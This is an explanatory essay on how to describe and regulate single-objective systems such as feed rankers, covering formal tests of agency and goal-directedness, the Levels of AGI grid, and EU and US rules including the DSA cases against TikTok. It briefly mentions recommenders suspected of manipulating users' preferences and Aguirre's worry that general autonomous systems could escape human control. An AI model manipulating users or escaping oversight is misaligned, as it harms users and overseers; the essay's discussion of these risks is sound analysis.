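These systems also provide some evidence on whether general models beat specialists. Language models with no special training lag behind at recommendation, even on small public datasets, according to He and colleagues. With that training, the model in the *OpenOneRec Technical Report* beat separately trained specialists on most of Kuaishou's tasks. On ten categories of Amazon products, it put the right item in its top ten 26.8% more often, on average, than the best rival. For toys, its success rate was 9.5%, compared with 6.5% for HSTU, a recommender design from Meta. The model was also much larger than many of its rivals and had seen far more data, so its breadth may not explain the whole difference.

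Training on several tasks at once does not always work best. The *OneReason Technical Report* found that reasoning made results worse when Kuaishou's researchers used reinforcement learning on several kinds of recommendation together, but improved them when they trained on only one kind, such as adverts or live streams. The researchers therefore trained a specialist model for each kind, then combined what the specialists had learned into one model.

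In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposes that a large collection of specialised services could do everything people want from a general AI. Each service would perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some would develop new services, so the collection could handle an unfamiliar task by building a service for it. The collection would be general, although no single service would need broad abilities or a long-term goal of its own.

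Meta's advertising already works a little like this. AdLlama writes versions of an ad, the advertiser selects from them, and a separate system decides who sees which version. But Drexler's model works best when people can divide a job into separate parts. Knowledge gained in one task often helps with another, as the Amazon results suggest, and it may be cheaper to train one broad model than hundreds of specialists. Language models are broader than a typical service in Drexler's collection, though people can still use one for a bounded task such as translation. If services prove sufficient, a company could have very broad capabilities without owning any system that would score well on a test of general intelligence.

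## How should single-objective systems be described?

Neither "narrow" nor "general" quite fits a company whose narrow services add up to broad abilities. People also describe single systems in confusing ways, saying that an algorithm wants them to stay online, understands them, or is already a superintelligence. Each description leads listeners to expect certain behaviour, so we can judge it by whether the system behaves that way.

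### What does it mean to say that an algorithm wants something?

Dennett argued that it can be reasonable to talk about what a machine wants. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do whatever those beliefs and desires recommend. The alternatives are to predict its behaviour from physics or from what its designers built it to do. Someone playing against a chess program can't trace its billions of calculations, but can safely assume that it will take an undefended queen. For Dennett, the success of such predictions justifies saying that the program wants to win, whether or not it feels anything.

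The phrase "the algorithm wants to keep me watching" helps predict which posts will appear in a feed, but it is a poor guide to anything else. Someone who watches several cooking videos to the end will probably see more of them. But a feed ranker can only put posts in order, so it can't telephone a viewer the next day or resist being switched off, as a person who wanted to keep them watching might.

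Several researchers have tried to turn Dennett's idea into a formal test. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. One is that the system is a *device*, which follows a rule that pairs inputs with outputs. The other is that it is an *agent*, which has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. They start with even odds and calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be under each explanation. Bayes' rule then shifts the odds towards the explanation that makes the behaviour more probable.

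One test compared agent and device explanations for the movements of a triangle on a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the agent explanation was about 900 times as probable as the device explanation. When it went round in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as probable. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because it was unlikely to have got there by accident.

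A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent, since the rule "turn on the heating when it's cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is easier to describe as an agent. It only reacts to the current position, but writing out its rule would take an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

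A trained ranker looks similar, but the method assumes that the observer already knows which actions serve each goal. Someone told that the ranker "wants clicks" can therefore predict its feed only if they know which posts people would click on. Most outsiders don't know this, and an engineer who can see the model's forecasts can instead predict the feed by sorting the posts by score. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on what the observer knows, and call the resulting probability subjective.

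### Testing a thermostat and a ranker

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might look as if it were trying to stop the water. They propose that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to prices, but the rock would not adjust to a wider pipe.

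A thermostat can be tested for agency by changing how its decision affects an outcome and checking whether it adapts. Here the decision is switching the heater on, and the outcome is the temperature of the room. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by this definition. Its designers would have reversed the rule if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent.

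The same steps work for a ranker. Suppose a video app can put either a comedy clip or a news clip at the top. Comedy gets a click 6% of the time and news 2%. Then the thumbnails on comedy clips break, and comedy's click rate falls to 1%.

| What counts as the system | What changes | Response | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater starts cooling the room | None | No |
| Thermostat and its designers | The heater starts cooling the room | The designers reverse the rule | Yes |
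| Ranker with fixed forecasts | Comedy clips lose their clicks | None | No |
| Ranker and its nightly retraining | Comedy clips lose their clicks | News moves to the top | Yes |

Kenton and colleagues also conclude that the finished system produced by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent, but that the system and its training process together are. The German news site's algorithm would have failed this test during the six days in January 2018 when it received no new personal data, at least for changes in one reader's tastes.

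Further checks help to identify what the system is optimising for. Suppose the app starts playing the top video automatically and records this as a click. The choice of video no longer affects clicks, so a system that was choosing videos to get clicks should stop responding to broken thumbnails. If it still moves news to the top, something other than clicks must explain this.

The other check separates ends from means. Suppose advertisers switch to paying a fixed monthly fee, so that clicks no longer affect revenue. The retrained ranker still responds to broken thumbnails, because clicks are its objective. The company's managers, who cared about clicks mainly as a source of revenue, may not bother to repair the thumbnails. "The algorithm wants clicks" and "the company wants money" can therefore both be accurate, provided it is clear which system each sentence describes.

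### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of degree. The measure is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The system doesn't have to pursue the goal perfectly, because the method uses whatever level of skill best fits its behaviour.

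In the paper's example, a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it, and chooses the cheese 80% of the time. Predicting the mouse's choices from the goal of getting cheese gives an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A ranker that always picked the most clickable of 1,024 posts would score 6.93, which is its 10 bits of optimisation power expressed in nats.

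A ranker that always picked the least clickable post would also score 6.93 on this measure, because that behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance. Any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation also looks perfectly goal-directed if one counts its own outputs as the goal. That description is true but useless, because it only restates what the system does. The score also can't distinguish ends from means. If a feed affects revenue only through clicks, it will score at least as highly for clicks as for revenue, whichever its owners intended.

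The method can search through many possible goals when nobody knows the real one. MacDermott and colleagues mention a recommender that people suspect of trying to influence its users' preferences. Researchers could investigate Russell's claim by measuring how well that goal predicts the recommendations. But they would need the platform's cooperation, because they would have to run different policies on real users and could not work from records alone. The calculation may also be impractical for a system as large as a real feed.

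Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry. Similarly, a ranker that appears to want clicks might be described equally accurately as wanting clicks from regular users. They also object that methods for measuring goal-directedness usually model one agent in an environment that doesn't adapt to it. People change what they post in response to a feed's ranking, and the calculations soon become unmanageable when several agents respond to one another.

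They conclude that a score measures only how well a chosen model fits a system. This seems right, but it doesn't make the score worthless. Optimisation power also depends on a choice of baseline, and people can still use it if they state the baseline. Similarly, "the ranker wants clicks" can be shorthand for a checkable claim if the writer says what counts as the ranker and which alternatives they considered.

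The word "agent" is less useful without such a definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that leading companies define it differently. OpenAI's definition covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which might include a feed ranker, depending on whom the ranker works for. Anthropic's requires a language model that directs its own process and use of tools, which excludes most rankers. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' idea and uses the term "functional agency" to distinguish what it describes from conscious experience. It also notes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency in machines than other people do for agency in humans.

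### Program parts with mental names

Engineers name parts of their programs after mental abilities, and these names can mislead people before anyone has tested the programs. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands something. McDermott suggested renaming it "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it understands. He also complained that the name of the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved puzzles, had caused needless excitement.

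Facebook's score for "meaningful social interactions" would suit McDermott's treatment, which replaces a suggestive name with a meaningless one. The current name describes what the company hoped the score would measure. If the score were called S0034, people would see only a weighted sum and would have to find out whether a higher score meant more meaningful contact. Similarly, the "attention" in a transformer is a calculation that determines how much each part of the input affects the others, and it need not have much in common with a person paying attention.

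Dull names can mislead people too. "Next-word predictor" accurately describes how developers pre-train a language model, but someone who heard only that might not expect the model to solve physics problems. McDermott's advice guards against both overestimating and underestimating a system, since people given a neutral name have to test the system to find out what it can do.

### Levels of performance and degrees of generality

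Words such as "narrow", "general" and "superhuman" describe ability without implying that a system wants anything. They are still confusing if they mix how well a system performs with how many things it can do. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the two in their 2023 paper on artificial general intelligence, *Levels of AGI*. Their grid has a column for narrow systems, a column for general systems, and a row for each level of performance.

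| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
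| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero |

"Levels of AGI" (2023) classifies AI systems in a grid by performance and generality. It put chatbots such as ChatGPT at the emerging level of the general column and left the higher levels empty. Those placements are now out of date, but the grid is still useful because it has a place for superhuman narrow systems. It lets a writer describe AlphaZero as superhuman at chess without implying that it has general ability. In the grid, only a system that is both superhuman and general counts as artificial superintelligence.

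The right row for a feed ranker is harder to find. The German news site's algorithm did better than the editors for readers with long histories and worse for newcomers, so its level depended on the reader. The right human comparison is also unclear, because no person could choose separate articles for hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. KataGo plays at a superhuman level in ordinary games, but some amateurs can beat it with the cyclic attack, and a single level hides this weakness.

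In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise the split between narrow and general systems. Many systems fall somewhere between a program that only plays Go and one that can do any intellectual work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five degrees of generality, from a single task to the full range of human cognitive tasks. A system that only ranks videos would be at or near the bottom, while one that can also answer questions about them would be somewhat higher. Where to draw the lines is still a matter of judgement, as it is in legal definitions of general-purpose AI.

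Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate a system's autonomy, the complexity of its goals, and its efficacy (its ability to affect its environment). Separate ratings suit feed rankers well, because a ranker can have little generality and a simple goal but considerable autonomy, since nobody approves each feed before a user sees it. A single scale from "weak" to "strong" AI would have to average these ratings together.

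### Are feeds, markets and corporations superintelligences?

Some people say that superintelligence is already here. In a 2017 talk, *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as very old, slow AIs with goals of their own. The computer scientist Danny Hillis has called corporations and nation states hybrid superintelligences, built from people and machines. Others say much the same about feeds, arguing that a simple task doesn't prove a system is simple and that companies have invested enormous sums in ranking.

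Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the term as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A feed ranker clearly does not meet this definition. The orthogonality thesis allows a very intelligent system to have a trivial goal, but it gives no reason to infer high intelligence from a trivial goal.

The case for calling corporations generally intelligent is stronger. No individual could design and build an airliner, but a company with thousands of engineers can, and it can enter a new field by hiring people who know about it. Groups do much worse at work that is hard to divide. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move and had a day to think about it. A corporation's abilities are also largely those of its employees, who have their own aims and may ignore the company's. Saying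 that a corporation maximises profit is therefore a useful approximation, but it is less accurate than saying that a ranker maximises its score.

Markets process information that no single person has. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, gives the example of a tin shortage. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without needing to know whether the cause is a closed mine or a new use for the metal. But a market has no score that selects its outcomes. Under ideal conditions, it reaches a point where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. There are many such points, and which one the market reaches depends on who was rich to begin with. Real markets can also fail to account for things that have no price, such as clean air.

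People who call these systems superintelligences are right that a system can be very powerful without being brilliant. Interrupted Thoughts' *Dumb Skynet* (2025), a newsletter essay named after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, makes this point without using the label. It describes feeds as mindless loops that promote whatever holds people's attention, and argues that they have distorted politics anyway. The essay blames feeds for more than its evidence can support, but it is surely right that a system with enough reach can do large-scale damage without being clever.

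The essay also warns that companies can avoid responsibility by blaming a machine for decisions that people made. Calling a feed a superintelligence makes this easier. Using the same name for feeds, corporations and markets also makes it harder to see how differently they can be changed. A company can change the score its feed optimises in an afternoon. Changing what a corporation pursues may require new managers or new laws, and changing a market may require a tax on pollution.

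The label would also leave no word for a machine that outperformed people at almost everything. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might not be able to control a superintelligence. His warning would be unclear if every popular feed already counted as one.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

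The US government has adopted an even broader use of the word. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on September 29, requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other official documents. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. His followers then chose "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence" in an online poll, with 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

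The order did not change the law. Statutes, existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A feed ranker fits that description well, so it is now a Super Intelligence in official federal language. A simple thermostat probably isn't, because the statute also refers to systems that turn what they perceive into models.

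A new definition may follow. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, 60 days to propose one for Congress to enact. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) puts the deadline at November 28. The White House does not appear to have published a draft by early December, but one may exist, since Kratsios only had to send it to the President. On December 6, Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the term's meaning in the order.

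Agencies have followed the order unevenly. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department extended the order to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. But Giella found a State Department web page that calls an initiative a Super Intelligence effort and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but six of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names.

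California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for language models that had reached real superintelligence or were close to it. The same two letters would then have different meanings in different branches of government. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey also expects the change to cause problems for organisations that have to keep their AI policies consistent with the law.

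The new name can also distract from ordinary questions. On November 13, when all flights in the United States were grounded, a reporter asked whether an AI error might be responsible. Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin replied that "we call it 'SI' around here", then added that nobody could rule anything out yet. Hendrix (2026) thought Mullin might have been joking (*Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). The public would have learned little from either term, because both cover everything from a scheduling program to a frontier language model. It would have been more useful to know which system people suspected and what it controlled.

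### One feed described twice

Someone might say of X's feed, "The algorithm is a superintelligence that wants you to be angry, because it understands that angry people keep scrolling." A writer could describe the same feed without the words "superintelligence", "wants" and "understands".

| Feature | X's "For You" feed |
|---|---|
| Objective | A weighted sum of about sixty predicted reactions, including likes, replies and reports |
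| Actions | Choosing and ordering 35 posts from a few thousand candidates |
| Time horizon | The user's immediate reaction to each post |
| Breadth | Ranking posts on X |
| Reach | Hundreds of millions of people, many of whom use it every day |
| Who sets the score | X's staff, who can change the weights without retraining the model |

The reach entry is incomplete because it leaves out how strongly the feed affects each person. The 2023 audit is the best available evidence of that effect, but X has since changed its code and weights, so the effect could now be larger or smaller.

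The loose description is partly right about anger, since the heavy weight that X used to give replies could favour posts that provoked arguments. But the model only had to predict the replies, which required neither a goal of making people angry nor an understanding of why angry people keep scrolling.

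## Should rules depend on how general a system is or on what it does to people?

X's feed can only rank posts, but it ranks them for hundreds of millions of people. A law aimed at systems with broad abilities would not cover it, but a law aimed at systems with many users would. The European Union has both kinds of law. The AI Act includes rules for models that can perform many different tasks, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on the online services with the most users. Some American states also have separate laws for powerful general models and for social media feeds.

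### The AI Act's test for generality

The AI Act calls a model "general-purpose" if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Companies that provide such models in the EU must document how the models work, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Much of this is meant to help other businesses, which may build one model into thousands of products and need to know its limits.

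The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a simpler test. A model passes if its training took more than 10²³ basic steps of arithmetic, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and it can generate text or speech, or turn a written description into pictures or video.

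A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text, so a model with one billion parameters would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission calls computing power "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but companies can estimate it fairly easily. The test favours language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which lets them do a wide range of tasks.

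The guidelines apply the test to several imaginary models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What the model does | Passes the test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of writing | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Generates music from lyrics and other prompts | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Sharpens images | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
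| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models the weather | No | No |

If the test and the definition give different results, the definition applies. So a huge model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, but a small one with unusually broad abilities is. The Commission gives no example of a feed ranker, but one that only puts posts in order closely resembles the chess program. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

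The EU AI Act adds further duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose providers must test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high impact capabilities" needed for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The legal definition of systemic risk also mentions a model's reach, but a narrow model with wide reach cannot qualify, because the category contains only general-purpose models.

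A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will do so. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company can then argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, though providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

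Other parts of the Act depend on what a system is for. It bans some uses of AI and classes others, such as some in hiring, as high-risk. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* (2023) reported that the European Parliament wanted in 2023 to add the recommender systems of very large platforms to the high-risk list. The final Act left them out. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for most of them and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

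### Frontier laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a test of generality with a much higher compute threshold. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A chess program or feed ranker would not count even if its training took ten times as many operations.

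The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 defined the models it covered by computing power and training cost. It did not require generality, so a very large ranking system could in principle have qualified. When the governor signed the bill, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

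Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This threshold spares small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of how many people a system reaches. A company can earn that much from a few thousand business customers, while a free service with a large audience may earn far less.

### The Digital Services Act

The DSA, by contrast, sets its threshold by number of users. The Commission can designate a service as a very large online platform or search engine if about 10% of the EU's population, currently 45 million people, uses it each month, according to Peers (2026), a law professor. A designated company must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including those from its recommender system. It must also undergo an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data, according to Search Engine Journal. Very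 large platforms must also offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

These duties don't depend on how much computing power the company used or how many tasks its software can do. A company could have the same duties for a feed sorted by a simple formula as for one run by a neural network.

A user count measures only part of a system's reach because it ignores how much time people spend on the service. Suppose 50 million Europeans each spend ten minutes a month on a shopping site, and 20 million each spend an hour a day on a video app. Only the shopping site meets the threshold, although people spend about 8 million hours a month on it and 600 million on the video app.

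The threshold also covers general systems. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, after OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. Such designations rest on figures that the companies themselves declare, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect ChatGPT's designation to have far-reaching implications for AI companies' products and for the EU's own rules. The Commission also designated Reddit and Roblox that day, and the three designations brought the total to 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

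### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission used the DSA to challenge the design of several feeds. It has so far issued only preliminary findings, which the companies can answer before it makes a decision.

The first, on February 6, concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. The Commission argued that a constant supply of new videos can put people into "autopilot mode". It also argued that TikTok should change the app's design.

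Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The company could be fined up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped to earn as much as $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

In July the Commission made a similar finding about Facebook and Instagram. It criticised infinite scroll and autoplay, and said Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

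The November 6 finding is the most relevant to single-objective systems because it concerns how TikTok's ranking responds to engagement. The Commission objects to what it calls the "rabbit hole effect", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness, isolation or body image receives more and more of them. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials knew of no earlier enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based recommender. One official said the case was about "addressing a business model".

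Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that when a user repeatedly watches distressing material, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" and recommends more. This is a complaint about using watch time as a proxy for interest. A teenager may watch a video about extreme dieting because it is upsetting, and watch time doesn't distinguish this from enjoyment.

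The law does not require the Commission to decide whether the feed understands the difference. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the case rests on two of TikTok's legal duties. Article 34 requires the company to assess the risks of its service diligently, and Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Commission says TikTok identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but failed to analyse them properly. If that is right, TikTok can't attribute all of the harm to missing information.

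TikTok told the news service MLex that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control over what they see. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, sides with the Commission and cites Amnesty International research. In some of Amnesty's tests, an account set up as a child's went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressing ones, including some about suicide, in under an hour. Such tests show what the feed can recommend to an account that keeps watching sad videos, but not how many children have the same experience or how it affects them.

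Dittmer also criticises the DSA itself. Companies write their own risk assessments, and regulators must then prove them inadequate without clear standards to judge them against. The process is also slow. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach the preliminary finding on rabbit holes, long enough for a platform to change its feed many times.

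Dittmer would prefer binding design standards, such as a ban on infinite scrolling and a requirement to base feeds on preferences that users have expressly stated. Clear standards would be easier to enforce, but they could write a poor proxy into law. In the Twitter audit, for example, the feed based on stated preferences showed people fewer posts from political opponents.

### American rules on feeds

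Some American states regulate how a feed selects posts, so they don't have to measure its effects. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for minors. Broadly, and with some exceptions, a feed is addictive under these laws if it chooses or ranks posts from other users based on information about the user or their device. The platform must get a parent's consent before showing such a feed to a child.

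This trigger depends on whether a feed uses personal data, not on how general the system is or whether anyone has proved harm. Even Facebook's old EdgeRank formula would probably have met it, since it took account of how close the user was to the person posting. The rule is easier to apply than one about effects, because an inspector doesn't have to prove that anyone is addicted. But it also covers harmless personalisation and misses harm from feeds that show everybody the same thing, such as one that sends every child the most shocking video of the day.

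Lawsuits come closer to regulating effects, because plaintiffs usually have to show that a company's product harmed them. Meta and TikTok have both settled prominent American cases over harm to young users. A settlement can compensate the people who sued and sometimes leads to changes in the product, but the court doesn't have to decide whether the feed caused the harm. Other companies therefore learn less from a settlement than from a ruling.

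### One recommender under both European laws

Suppose a company trains a recommender with 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it to rank videos for 100 million Europeans. That is a thousand times the computing power the AI Act's first test requires, and ten times the threshold for systemic risk. But the recommender can only produce a ranking, so it is not a general-purpose model and neither threshold matters.

The same company has more than twice as many users as the DSA requires for designation. Once the Commission designates it, the company must examine whether its ranking harms users, however large or simple the ranking software is.

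Now suppose the company builds the recommender from a language model, as YouTube and Kuaishou have done. If the recommender can still write, it meets the AI Act's first test, and the company would have to show that it can do little besides recommending. That could be hard if the model had kept as much of its general ability as Kuaishou's did. The company also couldn't escape the rules by keeping the model to itself, because the Commission counts a model as on the market if it is essential to a service for other people.

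The company's duties would also depend on where the language model came from. If it adapted another developer's model, it would normally become the provider of a new model only if the adaptation used more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the adaptation took 10²⁴, a thirtieth as much, the duties for general-purpose models would stay with the original developer.

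The two laws also overlap. Under *Recital 118* of the EU AI Act, a model inside a very large platform comes under the DSA's risk rules, and the law presumes that the company has met the matching duties in the AI Act unless there is a significant systemic risk that the DSA does not cover. For example, if engineers found that the recommender's language model could help people break into power stations, the company might need to deal with that risk separately under the AI Act.

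Changing the number of users or the type of service gives different results.

| Recommender | AI Act's general-purpose rules | DSA's heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| Only ranks users' videos, 100 million users | No | Yes |
| Ranks users' videos and can still write, 100 million users | Probably | Yes |
| Only ranks users' videos, 30 million users | No | No |
| Ranks users' videos and can still write, 30 million users | Probably | No |
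| Only ranks a streaming service's own films, 100 million users | No | No |

The last row shows that even the DSA's rules depend on more than reach. Its rules for platforms apply to services that publish material from their users, so a streaming service that licenses all of its films is not covered, however many people watch. A recommender like Netflix's could therefore influence what 100 million people watch without facing the heaviest duties of either law.

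The Commission now has a large part in enforcing both laws. The Digital Omnibus gave its AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes exceptions, including some high-risk uses, and says the Office also received new powers to investigate. These changes should make it easier to spot a general model inside a narrow product, but they do not change which models count as general-purpose.

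### Proposals to restrict general systems

Some proposals would forbid the most capable general systems while allowing narrow ones. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for this in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, because such systems could replace people and escape human control.

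Aguirre proposes that regulation become stricter as a system combines more of the three properties. Developers of systems with all three would have to show in advance that the systems were safe, and would be liable for harm even if they had been careful. A cap on computing power would block the largest systems altogether. A feed ranker has considerable autonomy but almost no generality, so it would avoid the strictest rules, though it could still face others that reflected its risks.

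The proposal depends partly on whether autonomy, generality and intelligence are easy to keep separate. A developer can often turn a language model that only answers questions into an agent by connecting it to a browser and a program that keeps asking it for the next step. A system with high generality and intelligence may therefore need only an afternoon's work to gain autonomy. Giving a feed ranker generality is much harder, because it would take new training data and new kinds of output. This is a reason to give generality more weight than autonomy when deciding which systems need early attention.

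Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, makes a more permissive proposal in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wants companies to build systems that are far better than people in particular domains, such as medicine, and stay within limits set by people. In the grid from *Levels of AGI*, these would be superhuman narrow systems. Suleyman argues that they could provide many of the benefits of superintelligence and be easier to control.

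Microsoft's medical work shows a difficulty with basing rules on how general a system is. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right about 85% of the time on difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors who had no access to colleagues or reference books. The product is specialised, but it works by directing general language models, which play the parts of several doctors. Anyone who obtained those models without Microsoft's restrictions could use them for other things.

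Medicine is a broad domain. A good doctor has to talk to frightened patients, read research, interpret images and know how infections spread. A system that did all this better than any person might be narrow compared with one that could also run a company, but it would be far more general than the Go program KataGo. The same knowledge could also help someone cause disease, so limiting a system to one domain does not make it safe if that domain includes dangerous knowledge.

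Draft treaties face a related problem when they exempt narrow AI. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. An international body could exempt fields it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Some exemption seems reasonable, because a compute limit alone would treat a large weather model like a language model of the same size.

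Inspectors would need to check that an exempt project was narrow. The training data and possible outputs are better evidence than the developer's stated purpose, which is unreliable because the same language model could recommend videos or write software. A weather model that learns only from temperature and pressure readings, and can output only more such readings, has no obvious way to learn programming, whereas a recommender trained on a large part of the internet's text does. An exemption based on data and outputs would therefore cover the weather model but not this recommender. It would also block some specialised products built on general models.

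### The case for using generality

Generality is useful as a trigger for rules mainly because nobody can list in advance everything a general system might do. Regulators can roughly predict what might go wrong with a video feed, which can only choose videos, but not with a model that writes programs, gives medical advice and controls a web browser. Rules about known effects will always omit some of that model's uses.

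Abilities also transfer from one use to another. A company may train a model to find errors in software so that its customers can fix them, but the same skill can help criminals find errors to exploit. A rule based on the company's harmless intended use would not cover the criminal use.

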